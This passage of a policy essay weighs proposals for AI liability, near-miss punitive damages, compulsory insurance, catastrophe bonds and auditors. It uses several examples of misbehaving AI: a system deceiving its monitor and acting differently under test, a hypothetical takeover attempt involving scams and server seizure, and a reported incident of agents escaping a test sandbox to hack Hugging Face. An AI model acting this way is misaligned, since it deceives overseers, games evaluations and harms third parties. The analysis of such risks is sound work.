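Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the constitutional problem and three practical ones. Small harms that correlate with catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts will improvise estimates of the correlation, and these estimates will vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. Developers will learn so little from the resulting awards about which risks to reduce that they may see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures.

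Weil proposes to estimate *N* by testing the model. For each catastrophe scenario, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is able to cause the catastrophe, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if able. If the figures for the clinical-trial system were 2 percent and 10 percent, multiplying them would give a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would add $2 billion to *N*. Weil calls the sum over the tested scenarios a lower bound because there may be untested ones. Experts can use the accident to help decide which scenarios to examine, but they can't raise the probabilities just because the accident happened. The jury has to ask what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, given the information the developer had or should have had.

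The second probability is probably harder to measure than the first. The system in the clinical trial fooled the AI that was monitoring it, and a system that can do that might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. An expert witness could then give useful testimony about what a model can do, but could say much less about what it would do. If the tests understate the second probability, Weil's sum isn't a lower bound either.

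Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a regulator has to make the estimate earlier than a court, with less evidence. That's true, but a regulator can often use a rougher estimate. A $100 million precaution that halves the catastrophic risk is worth requiring whether *N* is $2 billion or $20 billion, but the damages award would differ by a factor of ten.

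He also told Filan that juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to the average. But erratic juries weaken deterrence, even if they're right on average, when some awards exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, and one jury in ten awards $20 billion while the other nine award nothing. The average award is right, but a company that can pay only $10 billion expects to pay $1 billion on average.

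The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of danger signs. A fixed formula would raise punitive damages with each sign present in the accident. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary and points out that some signs, such as self-improvement, can be present to different degrees. He would welcome a better formula that a legislature could write into law.

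Weil's scheme might also lead developers to stop looking for danger. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability already discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks, and the scheme would increase the liability they face. A company could owe $2 billion because an internal memo put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent. In principle a company gains nothing by staying ignorant, because the jury also considers what it should have known, but the jury would have to guess the results of tests that nobody ran.

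### Trout's alternative

Trout would have the government charge for the risk in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a program in which the government covers liability for disasters and charges a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would answer regular surveys estimating how likely those disasters are.

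Developers would want to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect most others to be honest, honesty is their best strategy. The program could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would go to safety research, and the government would add more to projects that attracted many contributors.

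The great advantage is that developers pay even if there is never a near miss, and a developer that can't afford the fee can't train the model. But while the survey makes experts answer honestly, it doesn't make them better informed, so *N* is as uncertain as before. Trout also criticizes the indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. In his own sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. Unless the fees also reflected each developer's precautions, they would give developers no reason to be more careful, which is Weil's objection to taxing AI by size.

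### Whether small accidents come first

Weil's scheme works only if a dangerous system is very likely to cause an accident that can be compensated before it causes a catastrophe. It doesn't need many such accidents because, as he told Filan, the expectation of being sued is enough if the law is already in place. Ideally, in his view, companies would be so careful that courts never award damages. Besides the clinical trial, his example of a compensable accident is a failed takeover, in which a system scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps seizes the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down.

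Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil replied that developers usually can't be sure which kind of system they have, and that a slightly different version might well fail visibly. But he conceded that if some kinds of catastrophe come without near misses, punitive damages won't deter them.

Companies might also prevent the near misses without reducing the danger. A developer worried about the clinical-trial award could try to make its system honest, or it could train the system out of the particular deceptions that patients tend to notice, which might be cheaper. If the narrower training worked, there would be no injured participants, no lawsuit and no charge for *N*, even though *N* might be as large as ever. Weil recognizes this problem and wants courts to put heavy weight on the elasticities,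 but the elasticities only matter once there is an award to divide.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) still supports near-miss damages but says the largest risks call for additional tools. He also argues that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both small and catastrophic harms. This is plausible for those three precautions but much less plausible for training away visible misbehavior.

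### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A nonprofit suing OpenAI alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Within days, Weil wrote that the worst scenarios would involve weakened safeguards and broken containment, the same failures as in this incident. The incident is very close to his idea of a near miss. Such incidents may not be rare. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving.

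The breach led to at least two lawsuits, but neither is the kind that Weil's formula requires. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September under California's unfair competition law and its data access and fraud statutes. It says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it seeks an injunction against further unauthorized access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

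California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, comparing its conduct to a public nuisance. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes in the company's practices and impose penalties based on the money it made from high-risk parts of its business. OpenAI's spokesman said the state had singled it out over problems that other AI companies share. Weil's punitive damages would depend on the harm a company risked rather than on its earnings.

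Recklessness may be easier to prove here than Weil expects. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Bonta says the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. A 2025 California law prevents OpenAI from avoiding liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own.

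The harder requirement to meet may be a plaintiff with losses to claim. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, since the agents broke into its servers, but a company in its position may have commercial reasons to settle quietly or not sue at all. If a suit seeks only an injunction, *CP* is zero, so the formula gives no punitive damages, however close the incident came to a catastrophe.

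## Liability, compulsory insurance and regulation compared

Weil argues against relying mainly on rules that require safe practices before anyone gets hurt, with damages as a backup. Regulators, he says, understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them. If a precaution obviously costs less than the harm it prevents, a company that expects to pay for the harm will probably take it without a rule. Rules therefore matter mostly where the value of a precaution is debatable, which is where regulators are most likely to misjudge it. As described earlier, regulators must also act before any accident and can't easily make companies invent new precautions.

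This argument depends on companies expecting to pay. If the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, a regulator with only a rough estimate of the risk could make a better decision than the company, as long as it knew which precautions worked.

Weil also argues that liability doesn't require people to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a testing rule would cost $50 million and prevent an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. Someone who puts the chance of the accident at 1 percent would support the rule because they expect it to save $100 million, while someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would oppose it because they expect it to save only $100,000. But both could accept a law that makes the company pay if the accident happens, because the skeptic expects that law to cost almost nothing.

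Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state advisory report, argue that the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, where uncertainty is greatest. The case seems weaker there, because people who disagree about a risk can postpone their argument only if the company can pay for the harm once an accident has settled it. For harm beyond what the company can pay, Weil relies on near-miss damages, which a jury can't award without putting a number on the disputed risk.

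### Slow courts and overconfident developers

Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in May 2024 that tort law might develop too slowly for AI. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most claims settle without producing a ruling that could guide other companies. They also worried that if several companies could release a dangerous system, the one that most underrates the danger would be the most likely to release it. They compared this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction.

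Weil accepts that judges may move too slowly and wants legislatures to write the liability rules. Because companies respond to the liability they expect, a clear statute could change their behavior before anyone sues. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes liability depend on legislation, as regulation does, and the Rhode Island bills show how hard it is to pass even a narrow liability statute.

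A statute would help less when victims can't tell which AI system harmed them. Ramakrishnan points out that this problem could encourage riskier releases. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a private copy, and the victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the developer still risks a jury finding that publishing the weights was careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

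Weil's answer to overconfidence is compulsory insurance.

### How compulsory insurance would work

A legislature would set a minimum level of liability cover, which would rise with a system's potentially dangerous capabilities. The developer would have to find an insurer. Weil expects insurers to set premiums using what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer will deploy the system. They would charge more where the risk was unclear. A policy could also require safeguards.

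Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business, so ordinary updates wouldn't need a new policy. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would require a new assessment. If a developer could neither buy cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself, it couldn't deploy.

Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $10 billion of liability insurance. The developer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at one in 10,000, while the insurer puts it at one in 100. Without insurance, the developer would expect to pay $1 million a year in damages, but the insurer has to charge at least $100 million a year. If the system would earn $60 million a year, the developer would release it without the insurance requirement but not with it, because the premium is based on the insurer's more cautious estimate.

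However, the developer will shop around, and the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the cheapest policy. The winner's curse therefore remains, though insurers have long experience of pricing risk and lose money when they guess too low. Self-insurance is a bigger loophole, because a rich developer needs to persuade only its own investors, who may share its optimism.

Weil admits that the insurance requirement is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It looks a lot like a license, with insurers making most of the decisions about who gets one. Weil says the government could set minimum cover and check insurers' finances without having to judge which models are safe. But if the minimum is to rise with dangerous capabilities, the government would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much cover each one requires, and people who disagree about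 AI risk will disagree about those decisions too.

Insurance also can't replace liability. Weil and Arnold explain that if developers aren't liable for a harm, their liability insurer doesn't pay for it either, so the premium doesn't reflect that risk.

### Are insurers entering or leaving?

Insurers are removing AI from standard business policies, while a few sell specialized cover with low limits. CSIS's think-tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a news report that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. Some insurers may only be keeping their options open. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably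 aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Among the new entrants, Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes the startup Harbor, which raised $10 million and plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block the agents' bad decisions and insure the remaining risk.

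These products are mainly for businesses that use AI. Frontier developers need far more cover, but CSIS cites reporting that OpenAI had secured only up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, 3 percent of the $10 billion that Weil gave Filan as the top of the insurance market. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's insurance also didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

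The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries about insurability are exaggerated. They expect a market for AI insurance to develop as the cyber insurance market did. That market took about 20 years to mature, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

Weil thinks the market won't produce catastrophe cover by itself, because developers couldn't pay full damages for the largest harms and so have little reason to insure against them. Requiring insurance by law would create demand, but supply is also short. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry doesn't yet have enough capital to cover frontier developers.

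If a law required $10 billion of cover now, the largest developers would probably have to insure themselves. CSIS mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent companies. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it doesn't provide the skeptical outside scrutiny that Weil wants. A legislature would have to either start with a low requirement and raise it as the market grew, or restrict self-insurance and accept that some developers couldn't deploy.

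### Insurers or auditors

Several lawmakers want private auditors to judge safety instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Connecticut has already passed a pilot program that lets the state license up to five auditors, and certification will help companies defend themselves in court.

Weil objects to relying on licensed auditors because developers would typically choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favorable rating, and he expects developers to do the same with auditors. The government could revoke the licenses of lenient auditors, but recognizing leniency takes the same expertise that the government lacked when it turned to auditors. An insurer that is too lenient, by contrast, has to pay the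 resulting claims.

Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. He thinks this still works because the people who buy the products are usually the people at risk. But many potential victims of AI aren't customers of the company whose system harms them.

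Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS summarizes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. These insurers had money at stake but did little to make their customers safer. Weil does say that having insurers bear the risk isn't enough, and that customers should keep paying part of each loss. But an insurer can also profit by charging a high enough premium for a danger it doesn't understand, and his proposal doesn't rule that out.

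CSIS wants licensed auditors to give insurers the information they lack. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditor model, sponsored the research. The idea is compatible with Weil's proposal, which would let insurers contract out the evaluation. He cares that the auditor answers to someone who loses money if the audit is wrong. AIUC already requires its customers to pass an outside audit against its own safety standard, with new tests every quarter.

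### Who pays for a catastrophe

Weil has changed his position most on disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues had mentioned the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as an example of how a legislature can modify tort law. The act requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. After an accident, the operator's own insurance pays first, then every operator contributes to a shared pool, with the government as a backstop.

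In 2024, Weil rejected the Price-Anderson model for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so limiting the operators' liability does less damage to safety. But nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and he thought no rules short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability could do it. He therefore wanted developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. In his view, Price-Anderson makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

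By January 2026, Weil was looking beyond insurers for money to cover AI disasters. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go toward the damage and the investors would lose some or all of it. The developer's payments would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

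Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they add four to six times that amount to attract investors, which brings the developer's yearly payment to 10 to 14 percent of the money invested. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, though $5 billion would cover only half a percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

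The event that triggers payment is also hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster to verify but might not correspond to real harm. The bonds could also pay out once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold, but then one developer's carelessness could trigger another's bond. Investors, not the developer, lose the money when a bond pays out, so the developer's incentive to be careful depends almost entirely on the quality of the safety index, which doesn't exist yet.

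In July 2026, Weil limited compulsory insurance to harms that private capital can pay for. He noted that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than insurers could cover. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to price losses it could never pay, so he concedes that extreme risks will hardly affect the premium. For those risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so his best argument against auditors does not apply to the disasters that worry him most.

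For larger harms, he now suggests that developers share liability, explicitly following Price-Anderson's pool. Suppose five developers have $50 billion each and one causes a $200 billion disaster. Under ordinary liability, the victims can collect at most $50 billion. If the other four have to cover the rest, they pay $37.5 billion each and the victims recover everything. But the developer at fault loses $50 billion either way, so its behavior will change only if its rivals, who now have a lot to lose, can make it more careful. If the five split the bill equally, the developer at fault pays $40 billion, less than it would have paid alone.

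Weil also accepts public backstops, in which the government helps pay for losses beyond what insurers can cover, as it does for terrorism. His objection to Price-Anderson applies here too, because a backstop compensates victims without giving developers a reason to prevent the disaster. CSIS cites an industry report warning that the terrorism program works as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking. Weil never adopted Price-Anderson's limit on liability, and he still wants near-miss damages. But for the most extreme risks, he now also wants insurers to disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones, and the government to provide "targeted public oversight". In 2024, he had expected private insurance to handle much more of these risks.

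### Discouraging developers from looking

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test its model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Running the test is evidence of care. But if the result is bad and the model later contributes to an attack, victims can use the test to help prove what caused their injuries. They can also use it to show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. For this reason, Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from looking for danger, as it has with makers of toxic substances. He considers this especially serious for AI because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover what their systems can do.

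In 2024, van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested strict liability as one possible remedy, since a record of known risks matters less if victims don't have to prove carelessness. One of those colleagues, Ramakrishnan, now thinks it would be a partial remedy at most and might make things worse. Evidence of carelessness would still increase damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more dangerous to the company, because proving that would be enough for a plaintiff to win.

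Lawsuits can also make information public. Several complaints against OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. But plaintiffs made those allegations only after people had died, which is too late for the risks that Ramakrishnan has in mind.

If legislatures allowed it, courts could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan thinks this is worth considering but unlikely to be enough. He would require developers to investigate their risks, and would give independent parties the power to check that they do. He also worries that a developer awaiting trial for enormous harm it has already caused may have nothing left to lose, and so might race ahead with something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

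In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that liability will become increasingly inadequate as the main strategy.

Weil's insurance proposal is a partial answer. Weil says higher premiums for systems that are hard to evaluate would act as a tax on opacity. A developer that avoided testing would pay more every year, whether or not anyone sued. This is a good answer for harms that insurers expect to pay for, but a much weaker one for biological weapons or loss of control over AI because, as Weil concedes, premiums will barely reflect such extreme risks.

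For those, both men end up wanting disclosure rules. Weil and Arnold had already argued in 2025 that transparency requirements make liability work better, but they opposed any liability exemption for developers that meet them. Illinois passed such a requirement in July 2026, giving frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

### Limits Weil concedes

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) lists problems that better damages rules wouldn't solve. If AI systems spread political misinformation or interfere in an election, probably no one will have a claim that a court would accept. His list also includes racing between developers and the weak reward for safety research that competitors can copy.

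Strict rules at home could also drive development abroad. A foreign developer whose system injured Americans would still be liable in American courts, but the victims might have trouble collecting if the developer had few assets in the country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts that the most important one, between the United States and China, is feasible. Domestic regulation has much the same weakness.

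Governments are even harder to influence through damages. The law often protects them from suits, and officials care more about political consequences than about awards that taxpayers would pay. If the government nationalized the leading laboratories, liability would lose most of its effect, but so would most regulation.

Regulation has a clearer advantage in preventing foreign governments from stealing models. A developer could be liable for harm done with a stolen model and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Weil thinks protecting frontier models may require security rules and direct help from the government.
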